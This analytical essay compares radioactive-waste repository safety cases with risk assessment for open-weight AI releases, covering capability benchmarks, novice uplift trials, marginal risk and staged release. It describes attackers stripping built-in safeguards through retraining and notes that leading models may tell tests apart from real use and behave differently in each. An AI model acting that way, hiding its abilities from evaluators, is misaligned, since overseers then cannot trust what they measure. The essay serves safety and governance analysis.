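The evidence loses some of its independence if modellers adjust the flow model until it reproduces the measured ages. The match then shows only that the model can fit the data. A developer can avoid this by setting aside some measurements, predicting them with the finished model, and publishing the predictions with their errors.

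Natural analogues are natural systems in which some of the processes expected in a repository have been going on for a very long time. One of them, the uranium deposit at Palmottu in Finland, can be used to test the uranium solubility limit in the Finnish model. Becker and colleagues list that limit as 3 × 10⁻⁷ moles per litre, or about 70 micrograms per litre. Palmottu's deep, oxygen-poor groundwater contains roughly one microgram per litre, while the water closer to the surface contains about three times the limit.

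The deep measurements support the assumption that little uranium dissolves where there is hardly any oxygen, and the shallow ones show how much this depends on keeping oxygen out. Neither set of measurements establishes the value of the solubility limit. Deep water may contain little uranium because it has mixed with water that never touched the ore, and shallow water differs from deep water in other ways that affect solubility.

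Analogues are also a biased sample. Geologists study ore deposits that still exist, because those that dissolved long ago left little to find. Their surveys will therefore make uranium look less mobile than it is. Geologists also usually can't know how much uranium a deposit originally held, so they can't directly measure how much has escaped.

For many repositories, the most important limitation of uranium deposits as analogues is that other elements dominate the release. Iodine-129, which dominates the Spanish release, moves through rock much more easily than uranium, so a uranium deposit that has stayed in place for millions of years is weak evidence that iodine will do the same. An analogue supports a claim about one process, such as the slow dissolution of uranium oxide, and the developer still needs other evidence that people will receive a low dose.

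These weaknesses are serious, but few of them are faults in the transport model, so even a rough age or an imperfect analogue can add more confidence than another indicator calculated with that model.

### The case for dependent indicators

A developer can still use indicators that share a model to answer specific objections. A critic might say that people above the repository could eat more fish than the dose calculation assumes, but that would not change the concentration in the water. The critic might also say that the river could shrink, which would not change the flux from the rock. To answer these objections, the developer only has to name the uncertainty that each indicator removes, without claiming that the indicators are independent. The answer about diet is incomplete, though, if the release contains a lot of carbon-14, because the radiotoxicity indicators understate its harm.

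The value of a second argument depends on how much of the doubt comes from assumptions that both arguments share. Suppose the chance of a shared error in the worked example were 1% instead of 5%, and each argument still had a 10% chance of failing on its own. Adding a second argument would then reduce the probability of being misled from 10.9% to 2.0%, about the same level that an independent argument would achieve in the original example. Dependent indicators are therefore most useful when the rock is well understood and the surface is not, as in the far-future conditions they were designed for.

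An analyst can learn more from disagreement between dependent indicators than from agreement. Since the indicators are calculated from the same release, any difference between their curves must come from the parts of the calculations they don't share. In the German granite study, for example, Becker and colleagues concluded from the difference between the dose and concentration curves that exposure routes other than drinking water mattered most. When all the indicators agree, the calculated release may still be wrong.

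### Choosing which results to report

The calculations so far assume that the developer reports every result. A developer who can choose which results to report can make weak evidence look strong without publishing a false number. Comparing the Spanish concentration and flux with the SPIN, Czech, Dutch and German reference values gives eight ratios, two of them above 1. A developer who left out the comparisons with the Dutch and German reference fluxes could truthfully report six favourable comparisons out of six.

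The worked example shows how much selection matters. Suppose there are five arguments with the original probabilities, a 5% chance of a shared error and a 10% chance that each fails on its own. If the developer must report all five, the probability that an unsafe repository looks safe on every one is 5%. If the developer can calculate all five and report only the best, the probability that at least one misleads is 44%. Requiring two favourable results would not help much, because the probability that at least two of the five mislead is about 13%, compared with 6% if the developer had to name the two in advance.

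Dropping an indicator after calculating it need not be dishonest. Becker and colleagues judged the usefulness of their indicators after calculating them, and relative activity flux was among those they did not recommend for general use. It was also the only indicator that exceeded its reference value in any of the four studies. They had a good reason, since the Finnish limits applied to a particular site, but readers can check that reason only because the team also published the exceedance. A developer who dropped the same indicator without publishing the result might have an equally good reason, but outsiders could not check it.

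Fixing the set before the calculations start removes most of this freedom, provided the developer publishes every result. The list has to specify the boundary, scenario, period and amount of waste as well as the indicators and reference values, since a developer could otherwise pick convenient ones. If new evidence justifies another indicator, the developer can add it, as long as the safety case labels it as a later addition and keeps the original results.

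Repository programmes repeat their assessments over decades, so by the time a developer agrees on a list of indicators for a licence application, it usually knows which ones are likely to look good. The regulator or an outside group should therefore choose at least some of the comparisons, including ones that the developer expects to do badly on.

Choosing five arguments in advance and reporting them all also does not protect against an error they share, so the probability that all five mislead is still 5%. Lowering that probability would require including a test that the transport model could fail, such as predicting groundwater ages that the modellers have not seen.

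## Measures available for an open-weight AI release

For an open-weight release, the nearest counterpart of dose is expected harm, meaning the damage people would do with the model, weighted by its probability. For one kind of misuse, the harm that a release adds each year is roughly:

**Added harm = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × damage per success**

The formula leaves out anyone who tries only because the model exists. A developer can estimate the two chances by experiment, at least for today's users and tools, but nobody can measure the attempts or the damage before the release. If the estimates of attempts and damage could each be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the result could be off by a factor of a hundred. In the four granite studies, different assumptions about dilution and diet changed the dose from the same release of iodine-129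 by a factor of only about twelve.

### What expected harm depends on

The first unknown is who will use the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers who can modify a model on one computer, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users can then download. A risk estimate based on the average user's skills would therefore be too low. The developer also can't correct its estimate from experience, because it can't see how people use the copies.

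The harm also depends on tools and prices. The same weights can do more when someone connects them to a search engine or to software that carries out long tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a long run of a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

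Defences against misuse also change. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research organisation's work on the subject, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. How much harm this ability causes depends on how long fixes are public before users receive them, and the browser's maker can shorten that time.

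### Dangerous capability against a threshold

To measure dangerous capability, testers give a model tasks that a harmful project would require and record how many it completes. They don't have to guess who will use the model or how well prepared the targets will be.

In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two cyber benchmarks. ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far a model gets towards a full attack on each. CTF Archive is a set of difficult security puzzles.

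| Model | Weights | ExploitBench (%) | CTF Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | 65.6 |

The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. GLM-5.2's score differs slightly between the two assessments, so a gap of two or three points between models may come from the test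 set-up.

These scores are hard to interpret without a reference value. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of practice in Europe, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. Tse and colleagues say nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They argue these thresholds should be lower than for closed models, because the developer can't restrict access after release.

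The framework would set the thresholds by weighing a model's capability together with its likely users, the setting and society's ability to absorb harm. The same model could then be acceptable in a well-defended country and unacceptable elsewhere. This is realistic, but it makes the threshold depend again on guesses about users and defences, just as the Finnish release limits depend on a model of the biosphere. Z.ai, one of the organisations behind the framework, also has to apply any such threshold to its own models.

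Human skill is a simpler reference. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the expertise they require, from tasks a technically minded non-specialist could do to tasks that usually need more than ten years' experience. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. But these scores don't measure how much a model helps someone in a laboratory. An expert baseline resembles the 100°C limit for bentonite. A developer whose model exceeds the baseline needs further evidence, but the excess doesn't measure harm.

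The scores can also be too low or too high. AISI did not tune its tests to get the most out of the open-weight models, and CAISI left the models' built-in safeguards on, so both may have underestimated what a determined user could achieve. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test the greatest capability a well-resourced attacker could get by modifying the model. AISI's simulated networks, however, had no active defenders, which made them easier to attack than a well-protected company.

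### Benefit to novices in controlled trials

A controlled trial measures how much a model helps people, which readers of a benchmark result have to judge for themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks trying to learn techniques that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and worked without instructors. Of the participants, 77 chosen at random had access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

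| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among the 128 people who attended regularly | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The internet-only group provides the reference value. This is one of the trial's main strengths, because the comparison comes from similar people in the same laboratory during the same weeks. Analysts of natural radioactivity seldom have such a good reference. The team also registered its main outcome before the trial started, so it could not pick a convenient one later.

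However, the finding of no significant difference is very weak evidence that the models didn't help, because only nine people completed the core tasks. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

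After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate by 1.42 for a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by the core sequence estimate gives about 9%, though anything from 5% to 16% would be consistent with the data. The pooled estimate is the best single summary of the trial, but it deserves less weight than a registered result would.

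Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI access completed the cell culture task about six days sooner and got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial measured practical help directly instead of inferring it from benchmark scores, but its result depends on who took part and which tools they had. Most participants were undergraduates with four hours' training in using AI, and the laboratory was already equipped, so nobody had to obtain materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

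All the models in the trial were closed, but open ones have since caught up on general ability. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, GPT-5, the highest-scoring model available to the participants, scores 150 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. The index doesn't measure how much a model helps with laboratory work, so the match is only approximate, but the trial is now better evidence about models anyone can download than about the strongest ones. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released several more capable models by the time its results appeared in February 2026. A trial of this length will usually lag behind the model that a developer is about to publish.

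There is no agreed limit on how much a model may benefit novices. A 1.4-fold increase may be tolerable if almost no one attempts the task with harmful intent, but not if many people do. Choosing a limit therefore requires an estimate of the number of such attempts, which the trial did not need.

### How long safeguards last

Developers of closed models can monitor use, filter answers and ban accounts. None of this works once people run the weights on their own computers, so an open-weight developer has to rely on safeguards built into the model. The durability of these safeguards is the skill, time and money someone would need to remove them. Developers can measure it without guessing what that person wants to do, but they have to assume that future methods of removal will be no better than those tested.

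At present, people with access to a model's weights can often remove its built-in safeguards easily, and ordinary retraining can weaken them by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

Filtering the training data is more promising. The developer removes hazardous material before training, so the model never learns it and there is less for anyone to reactivate. Tse and colleagues conclude from three studies, including *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, that filtered models resist harmful retraining far better than models patched afterwards, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

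Filtering training data also has limits. The model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in a document or through a search tool. Researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities, so a developer can't be sure what to remove. The developer must also decide whether to filter before training, when it knows least about what the finished model will be able to do.

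Durability has no agreed reference value. One aim in the field is to make removing a safeguard about as much work as retraining the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at that year's prices for rented computers. A safeguard that cost this much to remove would stop most individuals but few governments.

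Another reference for safeguards could come from the IAEA's test for containers, which have to last until the waste is no more radiotoxic than a natural material. A safeguard would similarly have to last until defenders had fixed the weaknesses that the model can exploit. Current safeguards would probably fail this test. Their failures can also spread further, because one person who defeats a safeguard can give the altered model to everyone, while a failed container doesn't release the waste held in the others.

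Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is a poor substitute for testing how durable its safeguards are. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block offensive cyber work either. Such tests show how a model behaves as published, but even if it refused every request, someone could remove its safeguards the next day.

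### Marginal risk over existing tools

Kapoor and colleagues developed the usual framework for marginal risk. They measure how much a release adds to the risk from closed models, web search and other existing technology. Their analysis has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
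4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They claimed only that those studies failed to demonstrate an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong.

In their own two examples, they judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models ran on ordinary computers and had made such images much easier to produce, and because defence was difficult.

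The first judgement has not held up well. In 2024, the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for vulnerabilities with open models. The Firefox test shows an open model producing working attacks cheaply, before ordinary users could protect themselves, though it isn't evidence of malicious use. The team had written that it expected marginal risk to change as models and defences did.

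People still disagree about the fifth step. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's AI agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case is evidence that open models can help defenders, but the company has far more AI expertise than a hospital.

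Developers who assess marginal risk don't need to estimate the total harm from a technology. If a new model helps none of the people who already attempt some crime, the developer doesn't need to know how much damage the crime does. But marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover threats that nobody has thought of. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a forum post, argues that open models at the capability level it considers reduce some larger risks, because outside researchers can use them to study how to keep AI under control. A marginal risk assessment would not count this benefit.

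The result also depends heavily on the baseline. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scores eight points higher than the previous leading open model, but no higher than the best closed models. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Using those closed-model scores as the baseline therefore exaggerates what an attacker could already obtain and makes the release look safer than it is.

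### The moving baseline

Each open-weight release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If each new model raises the risk by 5% over its predecessor, every one can pass a test that allows small increases, but the risk doubles after about 15 releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem and finds that developers choose baselines inconsistently. Some compare a new model with a world without modern AI, such as one limited to 2023 technology, while others compare it with the riskiest models already available.

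By contrast, building a repository in Finland doesn't raise the uranium content of groundwater in the rest of the country, so the next developer can use the same reference value. An equivalent mistake would be to take the reference value for a second repository from water downstream of the first, after the first repository had started to leak.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post about advanced AI in general, points out that a developer can also keep each increase in risk small by taking smaller, more frequent steps, even if the total rises just as fast. Increases from different developers also add up. In the post's example, ten companies each add 1% in a month, or about 10% altogether. If this continued for a year, with each increase building on the last, the risk would more than triple.

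OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight release, relied partly on a comparison with existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this a "moving target" and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, adds that standards could erode suddenly if one company's lower precautions led many others to lower theirs. Total risk might rise even when a model offers nothing new, because accidents such as bad health advice tend to increase with the number of users.

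Defenders of a moving baseline reply that it reflects the conditions in which the developer has to decide. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so withholding an equivalent one prevents little misuse. A fixed baseline can also penalise a careful company, which would hold back while a less careful one supplied the same capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in a report that fixed standards could handicap development if other developers go ahead with weaker safeguards.

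The reply is convincing for a single release that duplicates an existing model. It fails as a rule for a whole industry, because each developer can point to the others and nobody is responsible for their combined effect. It also doesn't apply to the most important case, a model that exceeds every earlier open one.

Reporting two comparisons would deal with much of the problem. A comparison with today's models would show what the release changes, and a comparison with a fixed date before modern AI would show how much the total had changed. The fixed comparison needs its own limit, because a developer with no duty to act on a large total increase could report it and carry on as before. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their release threshold. A limit on that trend set by someone other than the developers would be a stronger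 protection.

### Time until a comparable open model appears

Analysts measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model with about the same score as a new open one and counting the months between their release dates.

| Source | Field | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | 6 |
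| AISI, for models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |

CAISI's figures come from the release dates of GLM-5.2 and the closed models that CAISI found most similar to it. AISI's range combines a lag of four to five months on short tasks with one of almost seven months on long simulated attacks. AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence because it had fewer of those simulations.

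AISI concluded that the gap in cyber capability had narrowed. Epoch's later figure for GLM-5.3 makes this less certain, but it doesn't establish that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests. In all the measurements, open models follow within a year, and usually much sooner.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates that public benchmarks understate how far open models lag behind closed ones by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results are consistent with this, since Claude Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 12 points on a public software benchmark and by 19 on one that CAISI has never published. Developers can train for a public benchmark, on purpose or by accident, but not easily for a secret one. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often rent open models from outside companies whose versions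 may perform worse.

AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before others get the same capability without safeguards. The reference value is the time this work takes, and using it doesn't require an estimate of the number of attackers. A software company that issues fixes every month could make good use of a four-month window, but a hospital that needs two years to replace its equipment could not.

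Using a past lag to predict the next one assumes that progress continues at a similar pace. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would reach similar ability between August and November 2026, but AISI said its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

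An open-weight developer can give defenders more time by releasing a model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Defenders could therefore start work while the company still controlled the model.

A developer deciding whether to publish also needs to know how soon somebody else would publish a comparable model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which did better on ExploitBench, by 27 July. If that benchmark is the only measure, withholding GLM-5.2 would have delayed public access to its cyber capability by about six weeks. This assumes that Moonshot would have released its model regardless of what Z.ai did. If Moonshot had justified its release by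 pointing to GLM-5.2, both companies could have called their releases harmless, although together they made the capability available to everyone.

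## Combining measures in a safety case for an AI release

OpenAI combined two of these measures before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It tested how dangerous the larger model could become if someone retrained it for harm, and compared the model with others that anyone could already download.

### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. High is a level in OpenAI's safety policy, and in biology a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

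Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Playing this attacker, they removed the model's refusals and trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release these copies.

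The table shows how the modified copies compared with other models. The outside tests were a joint project with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others; about equal on the outside tests | No better on any test |
| Existing open models | Equal or better on the internal tests; 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on the outside tests | No comparison |

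OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model had not reached High capability in either field. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI released the weights.

Testing modified copies revealed a capability that testing only the published version would have missed. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the published version scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy modified to stop refusing scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

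The two comparisons support each other less than they seem to, because both rely on the same kind of test score. The reference for biology is also imprecise, because OpenAI defines High in words and nobody can calculate how far below it o3 is. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so a model about equal to o3 may not have been far below that level.

Wallace and colleagues list further weaknesses. Their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points. They modified only their own model, which probably exaggerated its lead over other open models, an error on the side of caution. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases.

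### Later cases

Few developers test open models in ways designed for open release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four practices and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, did combine several kinds of test for its two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, released in July 2026. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), it ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and modified the models to find their worst-case abilities. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make a harmful ability easier to use. Test scores do not measure this, as Wallace and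 colleagues had acknowledged.

The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This baseline changes as new open models are released, and the comparison can't show whether the total risk is acceptable.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, has since published rules for its own releases. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control:

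- DeepSeek can release a model that is less capable than the strongest existing open one.
- A model that equals or exceeds the strongest open one needs more analysis, safeguards and approval.
- If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek can publish the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's "red lines", its limits on unacceptable risk.

The lowest tier has the usual problem with a moving baseline. The top tier is closer to a repository licence, because the developer has to show a margin below a limit and not just a failure to find danger.

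### SPIN's requirements applied to AI measures

Becker and colleagues wrote their four requirements for a safety indicator with repositories in mind, so applying them to AI takes some interpretation. The table replaces "existing models" with "existing tests", and its verdicts are judgements rather than published results.

| Measure | Whole release? | Safety-relevant reference? | Measurable with existing tests? | Weighted by harm? |
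|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability after modification | Only the fields tested | Partly: expert baselines and company thresholds | Yes, but the result may be too low | No |
| Benefit to novices | No, one group and a few tasks | No agreed limit | Yes, over several months | No |
| Durability of safeguards | No, one barrier | No | Yes, against known methods of removal | No |
| Marginal risk | Yes, in principle | Partly, but the baseline moves | Partly, with a lot of judgement | No |
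| Time until a comparable open model | No, it mostly describes other developers | Partly: the time defenders need | Only for past releases | No |

No measure passes all four. Capability after modification and marginal risk come closest, but no measure has a weighting that would let a developer add a cybersecurity score to a biology score.

In SPIN's terms, these are performance indicators, for which Becker and colleagues set looser requirements. A score for cybersecurity alone can qualify as one, because an indicator needs a weighting only when it combines different things.

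Combining five performance indicators doesn't produce a safety indicator. Germany's containment limit has the same weakness, so the German rules also require a dose estimate. A release case therefore needs at least a rough estimate of expected harm. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred is useless for comparing two similar models, but it can be enough to decide a case in which even the highest plausible figure is small.

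### A sample release case

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that may be the most capable open model for cybersecurity. Before testing starts, the developer and an outside reviewer agree on the measures and thresholds below and publish them. The thresholds are invented.

| Measure | Threshold | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability after modification | No complete attack on any of 40 secret tasks | Later tools, and kinds of attack that the tasks don't cover |
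| Benefit to novices | The whole 95% interval for the increase in success is below a factor of 2 | Skilled attackers |
| Durability of safeguards | No credit for refusals; credit for filtered training data only if the model stays below the capability threshold when testers supply the missing documents | Future methods of removal |
| Comparison with earlier models | At most 5 points above today's best open model and 20 above the best of January 2025 | Misuse that the tests don't resemble |
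| Time until a comparable open model | A closed trial period long enough for software makers to issue fixes, even if a competitor may publish first | Organisations that install fixes slowly |
| Expected harm | The highest plausible estimate is below a limit set by the reviewer | Threats that nobody has thought of |

The capability threshold is less strict than it looks because it rests on only 40 tasks. If the model fails all of them, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Attackers can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that modified gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each of their professional-level security challenges to solve 75% of them. The sample case therefore gives the model several hundred attempts at each task and counts any success.

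The rule for novices uses the upper end of the interval so that a small, inconclusive trial can't pass. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues would fail because its interval for a typical task reached 2.62. A trial with the same best estimate would need roughly three times as many participants to pass.

Giving no credit for a model's refusals is like the rule that a repository's safety case can't rely on monitoring after closure. In both cases, the developer can't count on the protection being there when it is needed.

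The agreement also has to cover conflicting results, because the developer will be tempted to believe the favourable one:

- If the model fails on capability but the trial finds little benefit to novices, the developer refuses release. A professional team may get far more out of the model than the participants did.
- If the model passes on capability but novices benefit a lot, the capability tests have probably missed something. The developer has to improve them and test again.
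- If the model fails on capability but existing open models do just as well, the developer still refuses release, unless the reviewer grants an exception and publishes the reasons.
- If two teams of testers get different scores, the higher one counts.

The third rule is the most debatable, because withholding a duplicate prevents little misuse and makes the developer lose users. But without the rule, the fixed limits would stop mattering once one careless developer exceeded them.

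The developer must also refuse to release the model if a result exceeds any other threshold, even if the remaining results are good. The same applies if no outside team had full access to the weights, or if the model changed after testing and nobody repeated the affected tests. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating them after any material change to the training, the tools or the form of release. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, so this rule would require repeating at least some of their tests.

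Refusal need not be permanent. The developer can offer the model through its own servers and apply again when defences have improved.

### The error that the measures share

The most serious weakness of the sample case is that testers may fail to bring out what the model can do. The capability score would then be too low, and so would any estimate of expected harm based on it. The novice trial also depends on how well the participants use the model, and even the expected time until a comparable model appears is estimated by comparing test scores.

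Comparisons with earlier models are partly protected from testing errors. If testers underestimate every model's abilities by the same amount, the differences between models are still correct, much as an equal error in every dose coefficient cancels out when analysts compare a release with natural radioactivity. This protection is lost if a new model has abilities that the old tests weren't designed to find.

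Underestimates have several causes. Tse and colleagues point out that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave differently in the two. They also warn that ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. Modifying the model directly gives a better estimate, but only for the methods that the testers try.

There is also little to put in place of a claim about ability. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify deploying advanced AI, sorts the possible arguments into four categories:

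- Inability: the system can't cause the harm.
- Control: measures around the system prevent the harm.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but wouldn't.
- Deference: trustworthy AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

For misuse of an open-weight model, the control argument fails because users can remove the control measures, and the trustworthiness argument fails because they can retrain the model. AI advisers would still need grounds for judging the model safe. The remaining argument is inability, which holds that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. Most of the sample case's six rows support this argument, so the case is closer to one independent argument than to six.

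A developer can measure how often its testers miss a hidden ability. It could train some copies of the model to hide a known ability, and ask the testers to find it without telling them which copies have it. If they find it in all ten copies that have it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, the figure assumed for the shared error in the repository example, they would need to find it in 59 copies without a miss. Even then, a planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

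Evidence from real use is more independent of the tests. During a closed trial period, the developer can see what people try to do with the model and how far they get. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic discovered, partly because it runs its Claude models itself, that people had used them in ways that could support biological weapons development. This evidence has gaps too, since careful attackers avoid monitored services. But it can reveal uses that nobody thought to test for, just as groundwater ages can reveal flow that a model of the rock missed.

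### Where the comparison with repositories breaks down

The sievert lets an analyst add iodine to carbon-14, but AI has no such unit. The Finnish release rules add up the ratios of results to limits, which makes sense for radiation because regulators assume that harm rises in proportion to dose. For AI the total would have no clear meaning, because half the score on a cybersecurity test doesn't mean half the harm. A model at 0.5 of its limit for cyberattacks, 0.4 for biology and 0.3 for manipulation would fail with a total of 1.2, even though these ratios don't measure harm on a common scale. Judging each field separately, as DeepSeek does, avoids false precision, but a model just below the limit in all four fields passes.

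People also adapt, whereas a radionuclide such as iodine follows the water. An attacker looks for the task that the model does best and the target with the weakest defences, so an average over many tasks can be badly misleading. A model that solves 5% of all tasks may solve nearly every task of one kind, and attackers will concentrate on that kind. This is why the sample case counts any complete attack as a failure.

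Repository analysts know what is in the waste at closure and can calculate how it will change. The published weights of an AI model stay the same, but what people can do with them may grow as tools improve and computing gets cheaper. In the cybersecurity tests, none of the alternative methods that Wallace and colleagues tried raised gpt-oss's score by more than four points, but that result covers only the tools they had in 2025. A developer needs a margin for later tools, and no one has a sound way to choose its size. The developer can test the model again after release and warn defenders, but can't withdraw the published weights.

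A model's weights don't decay as radioactive waste does. The nearest counterpart to decay is fixing the weaknesses that the model could exploit, such as software flaws. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve. Delaying release is then a little like keeping waste in a container while the short-lived radionuclides decay. However, the rate of repair depends on what people do, so a developer can't look it up like a half-life. In biology, repair may mean developing a vaccine, which takes much longer than updating a browser.

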